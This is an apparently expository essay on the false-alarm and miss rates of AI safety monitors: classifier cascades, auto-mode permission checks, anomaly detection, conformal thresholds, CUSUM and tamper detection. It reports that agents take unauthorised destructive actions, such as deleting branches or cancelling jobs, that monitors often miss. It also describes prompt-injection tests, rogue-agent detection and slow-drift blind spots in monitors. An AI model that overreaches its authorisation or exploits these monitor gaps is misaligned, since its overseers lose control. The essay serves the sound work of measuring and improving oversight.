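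The cost formula can justify even a filter this broad. Suppose one biology query in a million is dangerous, and a miss does a hundred million times as much harm as a weaker answer. The cut-off is then 0.01, so the filter should flag any question that a weapons developer is at least a hundredth as likely to ask as an ordinary user. Most biology questions might qualify. Both numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. A high enough estimate of the harm from a miss will justify almost any number of false alarms, which is a reason to distrust the estimate as well as a reason for caution.

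An average trigger rate can also understate how much a sensitive detector disrupts some users. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people doing unrelated work, such as spreadsheets, and the safeguards affected people who work in the guarded fields much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and sometimes switched to a weaker model halfway through.

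In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't publish miss rates from before and after the change. Fallbacks may have dropped because the filter got better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, because its threshold for flagging was raised, or both. If the drop came mostly from telling requests apart better, many of the original false alarms resulted from releasing early and could have been avoided without reducing safety.

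A detector can be so sensitive that it is unusable. Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to resist attack, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate they called impractically high. A later version, with better training and recalibrated thresholds, refused about 1.74% under rules for the same set of weapons. It also let through a smaller share of the attacks they sampled from their earlier tests.

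Users can also respond to a sensitive detector by turning it off, which can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. According to Anthropic, engineers at Gusto were moving towards bypassing permission checks entirely before the company adopted auto mode. On Anthropic's figures, the fast filter alone catches about 93% of dangerous actions and the full cascade catches 83%. If the filter's extra false alarms led more than about 11% of users to disable it, and those users' agents were as likely as anyone's to do damage, the full cascade would stop more harm.

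## How well an error rate can be known

The calculations so far have treated a detector's error rates as known, but they are estimates. They come from a limited number of cases that somebody chose and labelled, at a time when users, models and attackers may have behaved differently. Any of these factors can make a published rate wrong for a particular operator, or for a court that asks about a detector's known error rate.

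### Small samples

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for Claude Code's auto mode comes from 52 dangerous actions, so the classifier missed about nine. Another 52 actions of the same kind could easily have produced six misses or twelve. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. If $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96, one such range, the Wilson interval, is:

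$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For nine misses in 52, the interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is much more precise because it comes from about 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions, and its interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. In the million-action example, the detector would miss between 9 and 30 of the 100 harmful actions and raise between 2,900 and 5,400 false alarms.

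Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which works only for large samples. If a test finds no errors, this formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, as though the detector were proven perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail on small AI test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, did best among several methods compared on simulated yes-or-no results.

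A test with no errors sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the false-alarm rate is $f$ and the events are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ harmless events is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. It also warns that the rule can make such side effects look more common than they are, which happens when people read the upper limit as an estimate.

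A developer needs about 30,000 harmless events without an alarm to show that a false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. If there is one false alarm, the developer needs about 47,000 events. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's standard of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 harmless events without an alarm, and someone would have to confirm that all of them were harmless.

Published tests are often far smaller. *CertClaim* (2026) compares methods for checking whether a coding service runs the model it claims to run. One method raised no false alarms in 84 tests of honest services, and another raised none in 42. The paper's intervals still include false-alarm rates up to 4.3% and 8.4%. These limits are slightly higher than the rule of three gives because the intervals are two-sided. At a rate of 8.4%, a customer who ran the check every night would get about 30 false alarms a year from an honest provider.

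Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because harmful cases are scarce. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tested a safeguard by running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code 288 times. The agent never proposed a harmful action, so the test couldn't show how well the safeguard worked.

A more prominent result has a similar weakness. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack its models with malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded even with all permission checks off, so the test gives little idea of how many attacks auto mode would catch if a model did fall for them.

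### Labels and the harm nobody looked for

Finding no errors also means little if nobody would have noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reported no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. For a detector, the equivalent question is who decided which events were harmful, and how.

On live traffic, often nobody has. Developers can then report only a flag rate, which combines true and false alarms. In the earlier notation:

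$$\text{flag rate} = b(1-m) + (1-b)f$$

The flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate $f$ only if a tiny share of flags are true alarms, so harmful events have to be much rarer than flags. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real conversations. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful queries. If one query in a million is harmful, nearly every flag is false and the false-alarm rate is 0.05%. If one in 2,500 is harmful, most flags are correct and the false-alarm rate is only 0.014%. More than 99.9% of the traffic is harmless in both cases.

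Anthropic calls auto mode's 0.4% a false-positive rate, but it describes the 10,000 actions only as real traffic from its employees and doesn't say that anyone checked they were all harmless. This probably matters little, since the rate would fall only to about 0.3% even if ten of them were dangerous. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), an individual's collection of 4,000 real agent actions for measuring false alarms, has the same gap, since it describes the actions as benign but its field for harm labels still reads "unlabelled".

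Gaps in the labels distort miss rates more than false-alarm rates. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that looked routine to everyone, and the classifier may also fail to recognise these. If there were 20 such actions and the classifier missed 15 (both numbers are invented), the miss rate would rise from 9 in 52 (17%) to 24 in 72 (33%).

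Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves. The comparison leaves out harm in sessions that the pipeline didn't flag. It could also mislead if the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in one mode, because the extra sessions would lower that mode's percentage.

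An operator can look for missed harm by investigating a random sample of events that raised no alarm, but the sample has to be very large. In the million-action example, 17 of the 995,917 actions that raised no alarm are harmful, so a sample of 10,000 has only about a one in six chance of containing any of them. The operator can search more efficiently by sampling heavily just below the alarm threshold, where harm is more common, and weighting each case to correct for its higher chance of selection. The operator would still learn little about harmful actions with very low scores.

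Some labels are wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had people review 100 random cases from its benchmark of safe and vulnerable code, and they found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the labels could still be wrong. If 3% of the code labelled safe were actually vulnerable, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 3%. AWS also stops scoring any case on which reviewers disagree, which keeps doubtful labels out but probably makes the remaining cases easier than real ones.

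### What counts as one case

Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is per action. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions in a session, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.996^{200}$, or about 55%. If the same number of false alarms came in groups of four, they would affect about 18% of sessions.

The number of actions can be ambiguous because it may include actions the classifier never checks. Under rules like auto mode's, the classifier would check only 2,110 of the 4,000 actions in *SWE-BENIGN*, because fixed rules approve file reads and the other remaining actions. Twenty false alarms would be 0.5% of all the actions but 0.95% of those checked. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions include ones that skip the classifier. If they include the same proportion as *SWE-BENIGN*, the rate per checked action is nearly 0.8%, and the session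 of 200 checks has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

Counting related cases separately also makes a sample look larger than it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails on 160 inputs, made up of 40 scenarios with four sets of permissions each, and warns that its totals don't count independent scenarios. Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 were independent and none succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%.

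The effective sample size usually lies between the number of groups and the number of cases. If $n$ cases come in groups of $k$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is equivalent to about $n/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attacks would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones. But when every attack fails, the results give no way to estimate the correlation.

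Actions also cluster by user. *SWE-BENIGN* drew its sample from the actions of 69 users, ten of whom accounted for 67% of those actions. One heavy user with unusual work habits could noticeably change the measured rate, so the dataset's documentation advises treating each user's actions as a cluster when calculating an interval.

### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. They asked Claude Code to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how specific the request was, how many items it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job for a certain ticket when the queue also held similar jobs that had to keep running.

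For each prompt, fixed rules produced a list of the items the user had authorised the agent to change. Another model, Claude Opus, read the conversation and compared each action with the list. An action counted as safe if it affected only authorised items. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 27 | 22 |
| **Allowed** | 115 | 89 |

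Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). The 95% interval for the miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. The researchers calculated it by resampling whole prompts, so that actions from the same session stayed together. Among the 160 actions that the classifier itself judged, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculated that reversing the six disputed labels would only lower the miss rate to 79.6%, but this understates the possible error, because the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Even if all 30 were safe actions that the model had wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because 13 of the 22 false alarms came from requests to restart services, where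 the agent retried blocked commands and each retry counted as another false alarm.

Chance can't explain the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17% either, since the two intervals are far apart. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different kinds of cases, so both rates could be right for the same classifier. A miss rate is an average over the harmful cases in a test. Auto mode might miss 81% of dangerous actions that follow ambiguous requests like these and 5% of all others. Its overall miss rate on Anthropic's set would then be 17% if about 16% of the dangerous actions there followed ambiguous requests.

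Ji and colleagues say the figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while their study deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each prompt once. Their result doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%, but it shows that the figure doesn't apply to auto mode in general. A team that often gives its agents vague instructions about shared systems should probably expect more misses than Anthropic found.

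This qualification is easily lost. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) quotes the 17% and, in the next sentence, a rate "as high as 81%" from external testing, so a reader could think the second test repeated the first.

Anthropic's own tests also gave a range of miss rates.

| Dangerous cases | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Real actions in employees' sessions** | 52 | 17% |
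| **Synthetic data thefts** | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| **Clearly dangerous commands in a study with paid testers** | 1,053 | 11% |
| **Apollo Research's attacks, after changes to auto mode** | Not reported | 7% |

Anthropic changed the classifier during this period, so the cases may not account for all of the variation. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

False-alarm rates depend just as much on the harmless cases. In Ji and colleagues' test, the rate was 9.2% when the request concerned low-risk systems and 34.8% when it concerned high-risk ones. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier versions of their system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, one version refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, less than half its rate on WildChat.

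### Rates that change after the test

Even a well-chosen test measures a detector's error rates only at the time of testing. Anthropic measured auto mode's false-alarm rate on its own employees. By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The new users may word requests differently than employees do or work on less familiar systems, which could change the rates of false alarms and missed detections even if the classifier stayed the same.

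Changing the model inside a detector can greatly change its error rates. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to find security flaws in web applications. When the researchers replaced MiniMax-2.5 with Claude Sonnet-5, the detector's false-alarm rate for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser, fell from 41% to 9%. Its detection rate rose from 97% to 100%. The old figures would have made the new version look much worse than it was. After a different change of model, old figures could make the new version look better than it is.

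Attackers also adapt. Trajectory Labs' test used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those in the results. Someone who developed attacks against the current models, with auto mode running, would probably do better. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's competing system, but Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before publication, which could change the result.

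Operators can easily check the flag rate every day, and a sudden rise often comes from a new source of false alarms. A rise in misses is much harder to see. If the miss rate in the million-action example rose from 17% to 50%, the number of alarms would fall from 4,083 to 4,050, a drop well within ordinary daily variation.

To detect that change, an operator needs a set of harmful cases with known labels. Rerunning them after every change to the classifier, its instructions or the agent shows whether the detector has become worse at recognising them. Small sets are unreliable for this too. With two separate samples, an operator needs about 170 harmful cases in each for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 30%. With 52 in each, the chance is about one in three. Using the same cases both times usually requires fewer, because differences between cases no longer add noise.

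But a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers adjust the detector to it. Apollo Research partly avoided this by keeping a second set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the first set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks in the second set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that the improvement extended beyond the attacks it had studied. Both sets came from the same two-week project, though, so the result doesn't measure how auto mode would do against attackers who had studied the strengthened version. Testing that requires new attacks on the current version.

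Operators also need to renew their harmless cases. Before release, they can run a new version in shadow deployment and investigate a fresh random sample of its alarms, with separate samples for any large new group of users. If the false-alarm rate has risen on recent traffic but not on an older fixed set, the users or their work have probably changed. If it has risen on both, the new version is the more likely cause.

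## Detecting unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector learns what is normal from examples of harmless behaviour alone, and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Most operators have plenty of these examples, whereas the examples of harm needed to build a detector for known kinds of harm are scarce. An anomaly detector could also, in principle, catch an attack that nobody has thought of. However, it can raise false alarms, because many harmless things are unusual too.

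Every such detector combines a model of normal behaviour with a score for how far an event lies from it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* builds its model from an agent's successful runs. It records the activations at each step, which are several thousand numbers inside the language model just before it acts. A new step's score is its distance from the averages of those numbers:

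$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is one of the $d$ activations, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over successful runs. A run gets the score of its most unusual step, and the calculation does not measure harm.

### What can be unusual

An input can be unusual by itself. A customer-service assistant that normally gets short questions about deliveries might receive 40,000 characters of encoded text. The detector only has to compare this input with past ones.

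Other events are odd only in context. An agent that deletes a database table after a request to clear out old test data is doing its job, but the same command after a request to summarise a report should worry somebody. The detector therefore has to estimate how probable the action is in that situation. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, did this for decisions about drugs and laboratory tests in a hospital:

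$$\text{anomaly score} = 1 - P(\text{action} \mid \text{patient's condition})$$

When few patients receive a drug, giving it to someone who needs it can score close to 0, and leaving it out can score close to 1.

A stream of events can also drift while each event still looks ordinary. Suppose a support agent hands 4% of its conversations to a person, and this share rises by 0.1 percentage points every week. After a year the share is above 9%, even though no conversation is unusual and no day differs noticeably from the one before. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that fixed thresholds can miss such gradual changes.

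### Why unusual does not mean harmful

Suppose a hospital group joins a service whose customers have all been shops. On the first day, its agents take 50,000 actions, many of them on medical records in a format new to the detector. If 30% of these actions score above the threshold, the detector raises 15,000 false alarms, almost four times the daily number in the million-action example. They are false alarms because the actions, though anomalous, are harmless.

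Suppose a thief with a stolen password has an agent read 20 customer records an hour, just as the support staff do. After 30 days the thief has 14,400 records. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because no single action is anomalous.

Both failures occur because an anomaly detector estimates only half of the likelihood ratio: how probable an event is if it is harmless, but not how probable it is if it is harmful. If the hospital's requests are a million times rarer than a shop's among past harmless events, they get a very high score. But if attackers are as unlikely to send such requests as harmless users are, the ratio is 1 and the requests are no evidence of an attack. Because harm is more likely to take some forms than others, ranking events by rarity doesn't give the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio.

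*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, makes the best-known version of this argument. Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but network operators hardly used them. The paper attributes this partly to the task itself. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector is trained only on ordinary traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This makes sense only if the examples cover nearly all harmless activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. The paper also describes a "semantic gap" between reporting that an event is unusual and telling an analyst what it means for the organisation.

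False alarms have two sources. Some come from the rare extremes of familiar behaviour, and the operator can limit these by raising the threshold. Others come from harmless behaviour that is new, and a threshold chosen on past traffic doesn't limit how many of these occur. Collecting more examples helps only until a new customer uses the system in a way the examples don't cover.

Sommer and Paxson advised anomaly detection researchers to target a narrow kind of attack and to explain why it would look unusual in the data they had chosen. A general-purpose programming agent is a poor candidate for this approach, but an agent that only reads a product catalogue is a good one, since almost any attempt it made to open a network connection would be suspicious.

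The hospital study suggests that unusual behaviour is still some evidence of a mistake. Hauskrecht and colleagues trained their models on records of heart-surgery patients and had 15 physicians judge 222 alarms, with three physicians judging each alarm. At least two of the three found the alarm useful in 55% of cases, rising from 25% for the lowest-scoring alarms to 66% for the highest. These figures probably overstate the method's usefulness, because the researchers chose more of the strong alarms. Any two physicians in a group also agreed on only 59% to 80% of cases. In one false alarm, the system recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. The reason for stopping the drug was in the doctors' written notes, which the system couldn't read. A detector for AI agents would make the same mistake if a user had approved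 an unusual action by telephone.

### Conformal detection

Conformal detection is a way of choosing a threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a provable limit. The operator trains any anomaly detector on harmless events, then sets aside $n$ further harmless events and scores them. These are the calibration scores. When a new event arrives, the operator ranks its score among them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

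If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, such as 1%.

To see why this works, suppose the new event is harmless and comes from the same source as the 999 calibration events. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. For other values of $n$ and $\alpha$, the number of ranks that raise an alarm is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down, so the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. Ties can only make $p$ larger, which makes alarms rarer.

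The argument requires the events to be exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines this to mean that shuffling the events would not change their joint probability. The argument requires nothing of the detector. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure. A detector that gave every event a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of harmful events.

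Very low limits require a lot of calibration data. With $n$ calibration scores, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with 999 scores can never raise an alarm at a limit below 0.1%. Axelsson's standard of one false alarm in 100,000 events would require 99,999 harmless calibration events.

The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an operator uses a single set for every later decision and may have drawn an unlucky one. With 999 scores and a limit of 1%, the actual false-alarm rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99 scores, the range is about 0.03% to 3.7%, and more than a third of operators would exceed 1%. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that keep the limit for a chosen share of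 calibration sets, such as 95%, but these can miss more anomalies.

A change in normal behaviour affects the false-alarm rate more than an unlucky calibration set does. On the bell curve of harmless scores used earlier, a 1% limit on false alarms puts the threshold at 2.33. If the new hospital customer's harmless actions score one point higher on average, 9% of them set off false alarms. If they score two points higher, 37% do. The proof fails here because it relies on a new score being equally likely to take any position, and the new customer's scores tend to land near the top. Scores can also shift downwards, which makes alarms rarer and causes the detector to miss more harmful actions.

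*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) extends the method to cope with drift by giving the calibration scores unequal weights and learning those weights as data arrive. The aim is to keep false alarms at the chosen rate over time. This could help with gradual change, but it can do little on the hospital's first morning, when no past score resembles the new ones.

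### CUSUM and the time between false alarms

A conformal detector that judges each event separately can't see a small change that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running total of how far recent observations lie above normal:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $z_t$ is the latest observation's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations, and the detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. In normal operation $z_t$ averages zero, so subtracting $k$ keeps pulling $S_t$ back towards zero, and the formula stops it from going lower. If the average of $z_t$ rises above $k$ and stays there, $S_t$ grows until it crosses $h$. The best $k$ for detecting a shift of a particular size is half that size.

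The university lecture *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) includes a simulated example with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 5.597$. In this example, the average rises slightly from the 11th sample onwards.

| Sample | Distance above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

The total crosses the limit at sample 13, though no single sample reached 3, a common threshold for judging samples one at a time. The alarm was quick by luck, since the average delay for a shift this small is about 22 samples, according to a standard approximation that Bourazas gives.

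Detectors that run continuously need a measure of false alarms over time. SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines the average run length as the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while everything is normal and short after a harmful change. For independent checks with a false-alarm rate of $f$, the average run length in normal operation is $1/f$. A check that runs every minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore raises a false alarm about every 17 hours (1,000 minutes) on average. That is more than 500 false alarms a year, with only about one day in four free of them. An operator who ran the same check on 50 independent measurements would get a false alarm about every 20 minutes.

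A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5.071$ has the same average run length of 1,000. If both methods check once a minute, they raise false alarms equally often but take different amounts of time to detect a change.

| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Average delay, separate checks | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 hours | 39 minutes |
| 1 | 55 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | about 1 minute | about 2 minutes |

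Separate checks are slightly faster for a large, sudden change, so operators often run both.

CUSUM can also catch some slow thefts. Suppose an account normally reads 200 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 40, and a thief adds 10. An hourly check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would take about 440 hours to raise an alarm, by which time the thief would have 4,400 records. A CUSUM tuned to this shift, with the same frequency of false alarms, would take about 83 hours, and the thief would have 830. CUSUM can also detect the thief who reads 20 records an hour, but only if someone has set up a count of records per account.

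These figures assume that successive observations are independent. Bourazas shows that if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, a CUSUM designed for an average run length of 200 actually has one of 38, so false alarms come about five times as often. Measurements of AI agents are probably correlated too, since one busy hour tends to follow another. The usual remedy is to predict each observation from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

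The unit of time also matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies these ideas to detecting the point in an answer where a language model starts making things up, and measures run length in tokens. An average run length of 100 tokens corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, so a truthful answer of 500 tokens would set off about five false alarms.

Like conformal detection, CUSUM needs a baseline, and the operator has to decide how often to update it. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that change quickly and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that without these updates, the detector will eventually treat every day as an anomaly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn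 or drift.

A detector that keeps updating its baseline can learn to treat theft as normal. Suppose a thief takes over an account that reads 200 records an hour and raises that rate by 1% a week. A baseline updated weekly never falls more than about 1% behind, but after a year the account reads 336 records an hour. An operator can keep the original baseline alongside the rolling one and ask for an explanation when the two diverge. Somebody still has to investigate, because the increase may have a legitimate cause, such as a new customer.

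### Tests on language models and agents

Recent tests on AI systems show how large these problems are. *Structural Baselines* studied agents handling requests from simulated airline and shop customers, and counted a run as a failure if the agent left the task undone or did it wrongly without any error message. It combined the activation score with two others, one for tool errors and one for how unusual the agent's text was, and tested the combination on 165 runs, of which 144 had failed.

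With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector missed 37% of the failures. Its precision was 98%, but only because 87% of the runs were failures. The researchers calculated that precision would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did. The 10% rate is also uncertain because it comes from about two false alarms among 21 successful runs. The researchers recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

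Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the model's tool use. Using CUSUM, it accumulates the prediction errors separately for each of the three and raises an alarm if any total grows too large. In one comparison, the monitor missed 46% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%).

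The monitor became useless when Dubey applied it to a different model without recalibrating it. After calibration on agents running Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs by agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 on matching tasks. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs made the results good again, so the new model wasn't inherently hard to monitor. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent can therefore expect many false alarms until the detector is recalibrated.

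*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar trouble with long conversations. The researchers developed detectors on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, with 18 drifting and 12 stable conversations per model. A CUSUM caught six of the drifting conversations on one model and one on the other. A threshold rule on a different measurement caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in six and three of the stable ones. The detector also had no healthy period to use as a baseline, because the models' performance in ordinary conversations began to decline at the first turn.

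For comparison, *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of an agent going rogue instead of departures from normal. The best detector, a language model used as a judge, caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. A detector that used fixed rules had a false-alarm rate of 78%.

| Detector | Base rate in test | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
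|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from successful runs** | 87% | 10% | 37% | 6% |
| **Dubey's CUSUM monitor** | 48% | 17% | 46% | 3% |
| **Threshold rule, long conversations, first model** | 60% | 50% | 39% | 1% |
| **Threshold rule, long conversations, second model** | 60% | 25% | 11% | 3% |
| **Language model as judge** | 8.1% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 15% |

The tests used different tasks and definitions of failure, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does suggest that knowing what harm looks like helps detection, though most of the judge's alarms would also be false at a base rate of 1%. *StepShield* treats a base rate of 8.1% as realistic and reports a precision of 60%. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision below 0.2%.

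Many results in this field come only as an area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The area depends only on how the scores rank the runs, so an operator can't work out the number of false alarms or misses from it. *Structural Baselines* reports areas between 0.63 and 0.81 for its activation score on mathematical and financial questions. When the researchers changed how randomly an agent chose its words and kept the old baseline, the area fell only from 0.818 to 0.793. This small drop doesn't show that the old threshold would still work, because if every score rose by the same amount, the area wouldn't change, but every healthy run might cross the threshold.

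Dubey's results on other researchers' data show that the area under the curve can be a misleading guide to how many failures a monitor catches. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs that included 771 failures, the monitor had an area of 0.745. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Most failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which gave the CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence. It caught 51% of the few that continued for at least nine steps. On ATBench, another benchmark, the area was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor caught 31% of unsafe runs.

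Dubey also tried narrow checks that need no model of normal behaviour. One uses the tool results an agent received to recompute the total it reports, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of the failures that the monitor had been tested on, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after studying those failures, but they still caught 93% of failures in 120 new runs, with no false alarms in 64 healthy ones. This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow target. The checks work because the tasks had totals to recompute and a known list of required calls, but many of the tasks people give agents have neither.

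## Detecting tampering

A tamper detector compares a model, its software, its records or its hardware with a state that the operator approved, and raises an alarm when the two differ. Operators often know exactly what the approved state is, so changes are easier to recognise than unusual behaviour. But a detector can correctly identify a change and still raise a false alarm, because the change may have been authorised or harmless.

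| Event | Changed? | Authorised? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer installs an approved new version** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Engineer fixes a typing error in the model's instructions without asking** | Yes | No | No |
| **Operator installs an update with a serious bug** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Intruder replaces the weights** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Operator keeps an approved model that somebody poisoned in training** | No | Not applicable | Yes |

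A detector that only detects changes raises an alarm in every case except the poisoned model. The alarm over the approved version is clearly false. Operators could disagree about whether the alarm over the typing error is false, since the edit did no harm but showed that an engineer can alter a live system without approval.

Harm can occur without tampering. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely next tokens, so some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers.

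### Hashes, logs and attestation

An operator can check a file of model weights with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a string of 256 bits. An altered file has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of producing the original file's hash by accident. If an operator checked a billion altered files a second for the age of the universe, the chance of even one accidental match would be less than 1 in $10^{50}$. Attackers can construct pairs of files with the same hash for some older functions, such as MD5, but nobody has publicly done so for SHA-256.

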